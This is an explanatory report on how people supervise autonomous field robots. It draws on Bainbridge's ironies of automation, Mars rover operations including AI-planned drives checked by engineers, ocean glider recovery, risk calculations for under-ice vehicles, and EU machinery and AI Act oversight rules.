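A pilot may have seconds to respond when an autopilot fails, but a robot that stops safely in a tunnel can often wait. Bainbridge thought operators could respond manually if the process could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. A robot that has stopped at an unfamiliar junction can therefore wait for its operator to decide, but one that is slipping on wet rock needs an automatic response.

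Extra minutes help most when a supervisor has lost situation awareness, because the supervisor can use them to look at the map, study recent pictures and ask for more data. They don't restore driving skill, and they don't help a supervisor who doesn't know that a decision is due, either because they have stopped watching closely or because they believe the robot is fine. In the simulator study of operator expertise, most participants missed the robot's wrong turn, even with only one robot to watch.

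Other robots could also need help during those minutes, and a weak radio link may not deliver the pictures the supervisor needs, however long they wait.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from Li, Wickens and colleagues, who studied people controlling a simulated robot arm. In the meta-analysis, their experiment showed the largest benefits in normal operation and the strongest loss of situation awareness. It would be unwise to assume that supervising a robot avoids this trade-off. But operating an arm is quite different from following a distant fleet, and a field supervisor who has five minutes to think should do better than someone who has to take over at once.

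### Showing what the robot intends

A supervisor who can see a robot's planned route and the reason for it should need less time to understand the plan. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this general idea by making automation show more of what it was doing. The added information helped when the automation controlled individual components, but a third experiment did not find the same benefit when the automation carried out procedures itself. An exploring robot is more like the second case because it selects and completes whole tasks. Displays of intent are still worth having, but a team should test them with its own supervisors before relying on them.

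Bainbridge pointed out that a computer may weigh more factors, and do so faster, than a person can follow. The monitor can then judge only whether the result seems acceptable. For example, CSIRO's supervisor could not have recalculated the robots' bids but could see where each robot was heading. If someone has to check the details, the software must decide by a method and at a pace that person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

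### Catching up with a robot

A supervisor who returns to a robot after ten minutes elsewhere needs to know what has changed. In *Human Supervision of Robotic Site Survey*, Schreckenghost, Fong and Milam (2008) describe software they developed for this kind of supervision and evaluated with K10, a NASA rover. They wanted supervisors to be able to follow a robot's progress with little effort, learn when it reached a milestone or met a problem, and reconstruct events afterwards by linking them to recorded data.

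For an underground robot, a useful summary might give the route taken since the supervisor last looked, any failed attempts, new artifacts, the next goal and the time left before the robot turns back. Important events should come first, so two failed attempts to pass a gap would appear before 15 minutes of uneventful walking.

A summary can mislead the supervisor if the data behind it is wrong. After MARBLE's Spot robot fell, a summary of its progress would have listed a false corridor as newly explored ground. A few camera images beside the text would give the supervisor a chance to notice that the robot was lying on the floor.

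### Alerts that can fail too

People are poor at watching for rare events, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms with sound must watch for them instead. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months is unlikely to check. Too many flashing lights also confuse people, as the earlier arithmetic on false alarms suggests.

Good automation can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. A robot whose position estimate is drifting may correct the estimate each time it reaches a familiar place, so its track on the map will look normal. An alert based on the size of those corrections would warn the supervisor earlier than one triggered only when the robot gets lost.

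A second aid helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined this in simulated air traffic control, where one aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict and another provided a higher degree of automation. Having both could help people if the more advanced aid failed and the highlighting stayed reliable. When both failed, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention.

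Robot teams can easily build this weakness into their systems. If the planner and the progress alarm both use the same position estimate, one error can cause a bad plan and keep the alarm from going off. An alarm based on a separate measurement, such as body tilt, would be a better backup.

### Keeping a real decision for the supervisor

If people lose track of a mission because they no longer make any choices in it, leaving them some choices should help. Where taking over after a failure is a serious concern, the meta-analysis recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

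The choices a supervisor is given have to matter. Plants used to make operators keep a log so that they would look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing a button every ten minutes to confirm that all is well would probably become just as automatic. Creating artificial failures to keep people alert is worse, because people stop trusting the system.

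As a side effect, CERBERUS's time limits gave the supervisor a reason to update his knowledge of each robot when it returned. A CSIRO-style system could do something similar by asking the supervisor every 15 minutes or so which unexplored area matters most, before showing what the robots have chosen. If the choices match, the question has taken little time. If they differ, either the robots or the supervisor has missed something.

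These decisions take attention, which was already scarce in both teams' final runs. They make the most sense on slow missions, and the software should postpone them when a robot needs help.

### Practice for rare events

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, and using simulators where this is impractical. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions.

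The need for training grows as robots become more reliable. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". If each of four robots needs a manual drive once every 50 hours, their supervisor would drive about once every 12.5 hours, or roughly once in three four-hour shifts. If the robots became ten times more reliable, the supervisor would drive once in about 31 shifts, too rarely to stay skilled.

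Field teams can fit some practice into ordinary work. Riley's short drives through the course entrance, for example, gave him a feel for the controls and the delay. Driving a robot on safe ground at the start of a shift would do the same for other operators, with much less risk than driving it for the first time in a narrow passage.

Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures have the same gap. Employers train operators to follow instructions but rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on this point by arguing that differences in how people perform are indispensable, though designers often treat them as a liability to control. A training programme based on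 this view would change the fault and the terrain each time and let supervisors solve the problem in more than one way. CERBERUS's monthly mock missions, each in a different place, provided some of that variety.

Practice also affects how people feel about the job. Bainbridge described monitoring with no chance to maintain one's skills as a very boring but very responsible job, and knew of one automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. A supervisor who drives a healthy robot by hand may be doing it for similar reasons.

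### How long should a shift be?

The half-hour figure for vigilance is a better guide to how long one person should do nothing but watch than to how long a shift should last. It applies to watching a display on which very little happens, and a supervisor who also checks reports and assigns tasks has more varied work.

Short turns take more staff time because each new person has to catch up. If people watch for 30 minutes each and first spend 15 minutes beside the person they are replacing, every turn takes 45 minutes, so continuous cover needs one and a half people per desk. With 30 minutes of overlap, it needs two. Good summaries would reduce the catch-up time, and a team could also change supervisors at a natural pause, such as when several robots have just come back into range. Longer turns are more reasonable if alarms provide the continuous monitoring.

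### Operators who study their own attention

Supervisors may not know what draws their eyes or what they tend to ignore. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool to help them find out before they start work. It tracks a person's gaze while they watch two robots, each shown from three cameras. Afterwards, the person sees replays of some of the moments when they looked from one view to another, and explains why they left the first and what drew them to the second. A language model groups the answers into patterns, which the person can correct, and suggests explanations for further moments. Designers could eventually use the resulting summary of the person's habits to change how the robots behave or how the screen presents them.

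Twelve people who had no experience with such tools each watched eight minutes of recorded video of robots working in a kitchen or living room, or searching a hallway for a missing person. They rated their summaries 5.92 out of 7 for how reflective and helpful they were, and gave the tool a usability score of 75 out of 100. Several said they had discovered habits they had never noticed, such as looking away once a scene became predictable.

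A supervisor watching robots may find a stuck robot least interesting just when it most needs help. Using gaze data, the researchers scored each activity by dividing its share of the glances from one robot to the other by its share of the time. Standing idle, for example, would score 0.5 if it took up 40% of a session but drew only 20% of the glances. Precise arm movements scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below it. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find something new.

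People who watched the same scene agreed fairly well about which actions drew their attention, with scores between 0.54 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all three scenes, agreement fell to 0.24, so attention patterns that look like personal habits may depend largely on the task. The researchers also asked everyone to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked.

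The explanations are uncertain too. Participants gave them after seeing how the events turned out, and one participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues did not systematically check how accurate the language model's suggestions were.

The study did not measure whether anyone missed fewer problems or intervened better after using Attune. The robots were shown in recordings, so nobody could intervene, and eight minutes is too short to show how attention declines over a shift. To find out whether the tool helps, researchers would need to run live missions with experienced operators, adapt the display to some of them and not to others, and count the problems each group missed.

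## What changes when a mission lasts months or years?

The underground missions that supply much of the evidence on loose supervision lasted an hour or less. In that time, a team can mostly ignore wear, and the person who starts the mission also finishes it. Over months, parts wear out, energy has to last, the staff change, and the robot reaches types of terrain its designers didn't plan for. It may also be out of contact for hours or days, so nobody could watch it continuously.

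*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, an early NASA paper by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, points out that a rover needs more autonomy to run for a year than for a day. It also argues that a system that can call on a person for help is simpler to design than one that must handle everything alone. It says that rovers of the near future could not, for example, follow an order to go out for ten days, find interesting images and soil samples, and return safely. Engineers still plan a Mars rover's work day by day.

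### How a Mars rover gets its orders

A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so people plan in advance and see the results later. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) describes three layers of planning on Earth. The rover's own choices while driving are a fourth layer.

| Layer | Period covered | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | 2 to 3 months | Milestones, based on what the rover can usually do in a day |
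| Long-term plan | 3 to 5 sols | Which observations to make, with better estimates of power and time |
| Tactical plan | Usually one sol | Every activity, as exact commands |
| On-board choices | During a drive | The path round obstacles between waypoints |

A sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Tactical planning starts with the latest data from the rover and the long-term plan for the next sol. Scientists propose observations, such as a picture of a certain rock from a certain angle, and engineers run simulations to see how many will fit. One operator told the researchers that if a plan uses too much power, "something has to go". Once everyone agrees, the engineers translate the plan into commands and send them.

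Mean time between interventions is not very informative for a rover mission that depends on new plans from operators. Unlike a robot exploring a cave, the rover would presumably soon run out of things to do without a new plan, so most of the commands it receives are routine instructions rather than interventions.

### How much of the driving is autonomous?

NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance, a rover that landed in February 2021, had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. According to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026), it had covered 45.22 kilometres by 11 October, slightly more than its predecessor Opportunity covered in almost 15 years. Perseverance used its navigation software, AutoNav, for about 90% of its distance. Spirit and Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5% of theirs.

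People choose the waypoints, and AutoNav uses camera images to map the ground and find a path from one waypoint to the next. It can detect obstacles up to about 15 metres ahead, farther than earlier rovers could.

The 90% figure needs careful interpretation. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same share for the first 42.3 kilometres, up to 11 December 2025, but also breaks the distance down by driving mode.

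| Driving mode | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rover steers round obstacles by itself | 31.9 km | 75% |
| Rover follows the path from Earth but stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| Rover follows the path from Earth and ignores its own image analysis | 9.9 km | 23% |

The difference probably comes from drives on which the rover analysed the terrain but still followed the path sent from Earth. About 6 of the 9.9 kilometres in the last row would have to be drives like this for the total to reach 90%. The 75% figure is therefore a better measure of how often the rover chose its own path. Even when it did, it stayed out of zones that planners had marked in advance, much as CSIRO's robots avoided a fenced region.

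Both percentages also cover only driving, which takes up little of the rover's time. The distances and speeds in the same breakdown imply about 467 hours of driving in 1,710 sols, or 16 minutes per sol.

Even a mostly autonomous drive can take a lot of preparation, as Perseverance's longest drive in one sol shows. On 19 June 2025, the rover covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes and steered itself for 98% of the way, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Planners had timed the start for when the motors would be warm enough. They had also allowed for the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of the cameras for as long as possible, and scheduled a check of the rover's orientation so that it would not have to stop and wait for the Sun to sink.

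A robot can also lose the use of its autonomy when its surroundings change. AutoNav's original settings kept the rover off slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand. The limit mattered little on the crater floor, where the rover spent its first three years. Then the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and between 20 March and 24 May 2024 it could not use AutoNav at all, so people had to plan every metre. Engineers revised the limits, the command sequences and parts of the software. An average over the whole mission does not show this two-month gap.

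### Why operators find it hard to delegate

Operators who leave more decisions to a rover have to tell it what they want. In about ten hours of interviews, Chan and colleagues asked ten people who had worked on Curiosity or Perseverance how they arrive at a plan.

Scientists rarely begin with a complete idea of what they want. They start with rough estimates of what the rover might find and how much power and time it will have. Their aims become clearer as they and the engineers compare possible plans. Research on planning software, however, often assumes that the operator can state the goal fully in advance.

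Delegating decisions to a rover makes it harder for operators to agree on priorities, because they know less about the state the rover will be in when it decides. Suppose a drive may end short of a rock, beside it or beyond it, with plenty of power or little, and with plenty of free memory or little. The team would have to agree on what matters most in each of 12 possible situations. A fixed list of priorities would be shorter, but priorities change during the day. For example, a fifth picture of a rock is usually worth less than the first.

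Chan and colleagues therefore recommend software that lets operators work out their intentions over several rounds. They also expect operators to trust a system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes the wider mission into account. These proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them. The rovers normally departed very little from their plans, so the operators had little experience of leaving such choices to a machine. Nine of the ten operators also came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

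### Two drives planned with a language model

In December 2025, JPL tried delegating a different part of the work, the choice of waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along routes produced by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's own account, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, says that people contributed both before and after the model produced it.

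JPL's engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving. The model used pictures and slope measurements from orbit to identify bedrock, boulders and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. After revising the waypoints, it wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers split that part of the route into shorter segments.

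JPL says that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says that it had not seen the ground-level pictures. Anthropic's account seems more reliable on this point because it explains why the engineers had to change the route.

People therefore verified the plans, with help from a simulation. The simulation could predict where the rover would go and check that the rover's software would accept the commands, but it could not account for a ripple missing from its map. The rover's navigation software was a further safeguard. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several paths as it drove.

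According to Anthropic, which makes the model, the engineers estimate that using it this way would halve the time they spend planning routes. That is a forecast, and the two drives make up only about 1% of the distance Perseverance had covered by then. The saving also depends on how long it takes to check the routes. If planners mostly approve routes drawn by software, they may eventually get worse at spotting bad ones, just as the plant operators Bainbridge described lost skills they no longer used.

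### When the staff change before the robot does

Many of Perseverance's operators have also left during its mission. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left its robotic operations team, for reasons including other jobs, layoffs and budget cuts. Maimone and colleagues report that this reduced the team by 53.2%, and that the project replaced only 40% of those who left. The departures included the lead for mechanisms and the deputy leads for the robotic arm and for sampling.

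Wildfires also disrupted the team. JPL closed on 8 January 2025, and rover operations stopped for 12 days. When they resumed, 17.6% of the team still could not live at home. Their colleagues took extra shifts, which slowed work on longer-term improvements. A robot on a mission this long must be able to wait safely for nearly two weeks if an emergency on Earth stops operations.

New operators train for months and shadow experienced ones before they take part. The missions also rely on people who keep everyone else informed. Chan and colleagues assign 28% of the quotations in their interviews to this kind of work. One interviewee described making sure the right people "understand the constraints and the intent of why we're doing things". Both missions added roles specifically for coordination months after operations began, when the need had become obvious.

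The reasons for a decision can matter as much as the decision. The Perseverance rover measures how far it has moved by comparing successive camera images. This method, called visual odometry, reveals when the rover's wheels are slipping. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that the method failed 34 times and stopped two drives. For the third drive, planners turned off the protection that normally stops the rover after such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres.

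This was a carefully judged risk, because the rover's design allows it to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground there had proved firm. The measurements failed for another 26 metres and then worked again. A planner who inherited that setting without the explanation might use it on soft sand, where the rover could dig itself in.

A good handover should therefore include any temporary settings, the reasons for them and the conditions for changing them back. A summary of only the rover's position and health would omit these settings, which pose the greatest danger.

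### Ocean gliders and their pilots

An ocean glider is also out of contact for stretches of its mission, but the gaps are shorter. It is a winged underwater vehicle that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, moving forward as it does. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so pilots have to wait for the glider to surface before they can communicate with it.

A glider launched off Oregon in July 2026 surfaces three times a day after diving as deep as 900 metres, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Northwest's yanked ocean observatories start to return to sea* (2026). Each time, it sends its measurements by satellite and receives new instructions from operators on shore. An operator might check its position, battery and condition, then send a new waypoint or keep the current plan. A glider that travels 40 kilometres a day covers about 13 kilometres between contacts, so an incorrect waypoint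 can waste a third of a day before an operator can correct it.

Because the contacts are brief and predictable, one pilot should be able to handle many healthy gliders. Suppose each contact takes ten minutes and a pilot is busy for at most 70% of an eight-hour shift. Each glider surfaces once per shift, so the pilot can check 33 of them. Covering all three shifts would take three pilots a day, or one for every 11 gliders, and days off would lower that ratio further.

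These figures are invented, and real workloads depend heavily on how many contacts need a decision. Nobody has to work at night if a glider can safely continue on yesterday's instructions, but somebody may have to check every surfacing if it is close to a shipping lane or in a strong current. Contacts can bunch together, and one broken glider can take far more time than all the working ones.

Redwing is an example of that last problem. Teledyne Marine and Rutgers University launched this glider off Massachusetts on 11 October 2025, on what they hoped would be the first trip round the world by an autonomous underwater vehicle. The team on the launch boat included a lead pilot and an engineer who also worked as a pilot, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Redwing Glider Successfully Launched in Historic Global Ocean Mission*. The route in Teledyne Marine's *Sentinel Flight Data* has seven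 legs totalling 63,463 kilometres and is expected to take 1,553 days.

On 16 January 2026, 97 days into the voyage, pilot Cordie Goodrich received an alert that Redwing had aborted its dive. The glider had surfaced and could not dive again. Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery* reports that the data showed a sudden movement at depth, consistent with a large animal striking the glider and damaging its buoyancy system.

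Pilots could not repair that remotely, so the supervisors had to track the glider and find a ship to collect it. Redwing drifted for four months while Rutgers students and ocean modellers forecast where it would go. On 18 May, the request for help reached OceanOPS, a centre that supports ocean observation worldwide. Its staff found that a sailing research vessel, the Malizia Explorer, was passing nearby on its way back from Antarctica, and the crew picked Redwing up the next day.

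Redwing was recovered before it completed even the first leg of its circumnavigation, to Gran Canaria. The circumnavigation remains unfinished, although Ocean News & Technology's *Redwing Takes a Pause in Global Autonomous Journey for Repairs* presents the recovery as an interruption. The glider survived because it floated where satellites could locate it and a ship could reach it. In Zilberstein's terms, it was in a live state, though help took 123 days to arrive.

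### Watching a vehicle before it goes under the ice

The same damage under an ice shelf could easily have ended the mission, since a vehicle there can't surface to call for help and no ship can reach it. Teams that send vehicles under ice therefore have a strong reason to find faults beforehand.

Risk studies of the Autosub vehicles, a British family of research submarines, use a monitoring distance, which is the first few kilometres of a mission, when the team watches the vehicle and can still recover it. The team sends the vehicle under the ice only if nothing goes wrong over that distance. This helps more if faults tend to appear early.

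A common way to describe this is the Weibull distribution, which gives the probability that a vehicle travels a distance *x* without a failure:

S(*x*) = e^(−(*x*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here, *λ* is the scale, a distance that sets the vehicle's overall reliability, and *k* is the shape. If *k* is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels, as it would if most failures came from faults that appear early, such as loose connectors or wrong settings. If *k* is 1, the risk stays the same. If *k* is above 1, the risk rises, as with parts that wear out.

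Take an illustrative vehicle with a scale of 1,000 kilometres and a shape of 0.5, which has to travel 100 kilometres under ice. Without monitoring, its chance of survival is:

S(100) = e^(−√0.1) = e^(−0.316) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the team first watches it travel 20 kilometres in open water without a failure. By the end of the mission it will have travelled 120 kilometres in all. The chance that it survives the part under ice, given that it has survived the first 20, is:

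S(120) ÷ S(20) = e^(−0.346) ÷ e^(−0.141) ≈ 0.81

The next table gives the chance of surviving 100 kilometres under ice after various monitoring distances, for three shapes and the same scale.

| Monitoring distance | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 5 km | 0.78 | 0.905 | 0.989 |
| 10 km | 0.79 | 0.905 | 0.988 |
| 20 km | 0.81 | 0.905 | 0.986 |
| 50 km | 0.85 | 0.905 | 0.980 |

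With a shape of 0.5, monitoring the first five kilometres reduces the mission's risk more than monitoring the 30 kilometres between 20 and 50. With a shape of 1, monitoring does not reduce the risk, because a vehicle that has run for 20 kilometres is no safer than a new one. With a shape of 2, monitoring slightly increases the risk, because it uses up some of the vehicle's life.

Monitoring moves some failures to open water, where people can deal with them, but it doesn't make the vehicle itself more reliable. Out of 100 launches with a shape of 0.5 and 20 kilometres of monitoring, about 13 would fail in open water, 16 would fail under the ice and 71 would succeed. Without monitoring, about 27 would fail under the ice. The team avoids 11 losses but has to recover 13 vehicles and try again, which is probably worthwhile if losing a vehicle is much worse than losing a day.

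The calculation assumes that the team notices every fault during monitoring and can recover the vehicle each time. It also assumes that the vehicle faces the same dangers in open water as under the ice, so it leaves out collisions with the underside of an ice shelf. The shape is hard to estimate from a few dozen missions, yet it determines whether monitoring is worthwhile.

Launch checks don't help with some faults. Redwing had travelled for three months without serious trouble, and an animal could have struck it on any day of its voyage, so watching its first 20 kilometres more closely would not have helped.

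### Fifteen months on a crater rim

Experience with gliders and under-ice vehicles suggests a pattern for long missions in which operators pay close attention at launch, at scheduled contacts and after something has gone wrong, and leave the robot alone in between.

A ground robot that works for months is a useful test of this pattern, since the forest robots and the forklift ran for only minutes or hours at a time. Maimone and colleagues describe the problems Perseverance had over 15 months, from September 2024 to December 2025, as it climbed out of Jezero Crater and explored the rim. The table lists several of these problems and how the operators responded.

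| Date | What prompted the change | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | Wheels slipped on a loose, steep hill, and many drives stopped early | Found a rockier route, and drove across the slope and backwards |
| After the climb | Steering motors repeatedly stopped with electrical faults | Corrected an earlier change to the motor settings |
| November–December 2024 | Visual odometry failed on featureless ground | Relaxed the check for one drive |
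| August 2025 | AutoNav was too cautious for rough terrain | Installed 14 changes to the driving and positioning software |
| September 2025 | Tests on Earth showed that the brakes wore more than expected | Added a gentler start-up for the motors |

The first three rows fit the pattern because people responded to faults. The daily plans also fit, since they are scheduled contacts. The table can't show how important launch is, because the rover had already been on Mars for more than three years.

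The last two rows don't fit so well, because no single breakdown led to the software update or the new start-up routine. People noticed that the terrain had become harder than the original settings allowed for, and that the machine was ageing in a way their models had missed. Engineers had designed the rover for 20 kilometres of driving and tested its motors for 40. When NASA asked for another decade or more of operation, the engineers retested the motors for 150 kilometres, enough to approve them for 100 with a margin. That work revealed the brake problem before any brake failed on Mars.

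This kind of maintenance can delay other work. To run the motor tests, engineers took parts from the full-size test rover on Earth, so they couldn't use it to check all the new driving software. They sent the update but left some features switched off until they could finish testing them.

The steering faults show that interventions can cause new faults. Engineers had changed some settings to prevent one type of brake fault, and the change caused another. A supervisor usually sees a bad command go wrong within minutes on an hour-long mission, but on a long mission the harm may appear later, on different terrain, when somebody else is on duty.

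The operators also made strategic decisions about risk that had little to do with faults. In March 2025, scientists wanted to grind a patch on a rock that was more uneven than the team's guidelines allowed. The team accepted the risk, and the drill slipped before it could finish. In July, they tried a rock small enough to move under the drill. The engineers concluded that the attempt could waste time but would not damage the rover. The rock did move, but by then the drill had cut deep enough for the scientists to use the patch. At another site, the rover's wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists decided to go elsewhere.

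Maimone and colleagues describe only notable problems, so their account doesn't show how often operators intervened. The rover also has unusually strong support. Up to 60 engineers have worked on its robotic operations alone, and they have a simulator, spare hardware and time to investigate a motor that draws too much current. A company that leaves a robot in a mine for a year will probably have a handful of people for its whole fleet. Before the robot goes in, the company will need to decide who will check for wear and who may change a safety limit, because those jobs are easy to neglect while the robot still appears to be working.

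## What supervision do laws and standards require?

If a company leaves robots in a mine for a year, the law may determine some of its staffing. A rule can require somebody to watch a machine continuously, to be able to stop it, or to answer for any harm it causes. These duties can fall on different people. For example, a worker in a control room might watch the machine, anyone near it might press a stop button, and the company might pay for the damage.

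EU machinery law, the EU's AI Act, the US drone rules and a new code for autonomous ships each combine the three duties differently.

### A supervisor who need not watch all the time

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, which explains how the 2026 changes to EU AI law affect machines, gives the same date. Until then, machines are covered by an older directive that is based on a driver or operator being responsible for a machine's movement.

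The new regulation excludes aircraft, seagoing vessels, military and police machines, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. The laboratory exclusion probably does not cover machines used in a forest or a mine, and anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer. A university team that takes its own robot into a European mine may therefore have to comply.

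The regulation distinguishes a driver, who is responsible for a machine's movement, from a supervisor, who is responsible only for supervising it. It defines the "supervisory function" as "remote non permanent surveillance" by a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders, so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously. Another clause directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits the evidence on how quickly attention fades.

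In return, the machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones, that require intervention. MARBLE's Spot would have had difficulty meeting the alert requirement because it had no way to detect its own fall.

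The supervisory function may allow only three remote actions: stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by Europe's farm-machinery makers, similarly describes a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop and restart the machine. The supervisor may take any of the three actions only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition would block a remote stop when a camera fails.

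The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders, so the supervision requirement matters less than it seems to. Depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment, the machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both. The forklift that stopped for every possible obstacle shows how many interventions detecting obstacles can require.

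The regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, but a complete and accurate view of 20 machines is much harder to provide than a view of one.

### May a supervisor set a new goal?

Setting a waypoint is not among the three permitted actions, and neither is drawing a priority region or driving with a joystick.

Under the regulation, anyone who guides a machine by remote control is a driver, so Riley would have been one for the ten minutes he spent steering a Spot through the fog. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. When the connection kept dropping during Riley's attempt on the stairs, the robot would have had to stop whenever a gap exceeded the set time.

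It is less clear whether a supervisor may give the machine a new goal during a mission. On a strict reading, a supervisor may only stop, start or secure the machine, so a system that accepts new goals does not comply. On a looser reading, that limit applies only to the supervisory function, and the same person may also set goals as an operator. In support of the looser reading, someone has to tell any machine where to work, and the regulation's definition of an operator includes people who operate or adjust a machine.

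The looser reading makes more sense for an ordinary waypoint, because the robot still detects people and obstacles by itself. It is easier to defend if the waypoint lies within the travel and working areas that the manufacturer has to describe in the instructions. The argument is weaker when the waypoint is meant to send the robot somewhere its software rates as too risky, because this changes the danger as well as the job, and the manufacturer may never have assessed the new danger.

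According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission plans to publish guidance on interpreting the regulation in the last quarter of 2026, but in October the guidance's editors were still working on the part about autonomous mobile machines. The guidance will not be legally binding.

DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a French government document on automated road transport law, counts telling a vehicle to choose or change its route as a remote intervention. Only an authorised person with a driving licence for that type of vehicle may carry one out. French law also separates the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures. Under a rule like this, moving a robot's waypoint would require a qualified person even though the robot does all the driving.

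### When the machine loses contact

The Machinery Regulation does not allow an autonomous machine to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. If "active" means having a working connection, an exploration robot would have to stop whenever it left radio range. MARBLE's robots and the CERBERUS ANYmals kept exploring out of contact, which gave them much of their value. Stopping could also strand a robot, because it can't receive the command to start again while out of range.

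If "active" only means that the function is switched on and someone is assigned to it, a robot could continue during a gap in contact. But during the gap, the supervisor would not have the complete and accurate view that the same clause requires.

Manufacturers of underground robots can also argue that a safety requirement doesn't apply to them, because the regulation imposes each requirement only where the relevant hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresees. In a sealed mine with nobody inside, a robot that keeps walking mostly risks damaging itself. The same robot could injure someone in a working mine, so a manufacturer who relies on this argument would have to make sure that customers keep people out.

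### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is more specific about what the person must be able to understand. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
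- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it has decided
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's level of autonomy and the way people use it. It does not require a person to watch every moment, but a stop button alone would not be enough. The CERBERUS supervisor lacked the understanding that Article 14 requires, because the map showed a trapped robot's last position but gave no sign that it was stuck.

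A field robot that uses AI is high-risk only if it meets further conditions. Under one set, which comes from product law, the AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need an assessment by an independent body. A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

The machines that need the stricter assessment include those whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot would probably be high-risk if it used such software to recognise people and avoid hitting them, but probably not if it used the software only to recognise backpacks and had a conventional laser scanner to prevent collisions. It is not obvious from the wording whether a model that stops learning before its release counts as "self-evolving". The Commission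 has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

A system can also be high-risk because of how people use it. The AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as serving as a safety component in the operation of electricity or water supplies, so a robot that inspects a dam could be high-risk if the operators' safety depends on its software.

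In July 2026, the European Union amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the law's scope and delayed its high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for those that are high-risk through product law.

For most field robots, the more important change is that the amendment took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only because it is a machine. Instead, the Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without them.

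Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this gap. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The supervisory function and the duty to detect people will still apply throughout the gap.

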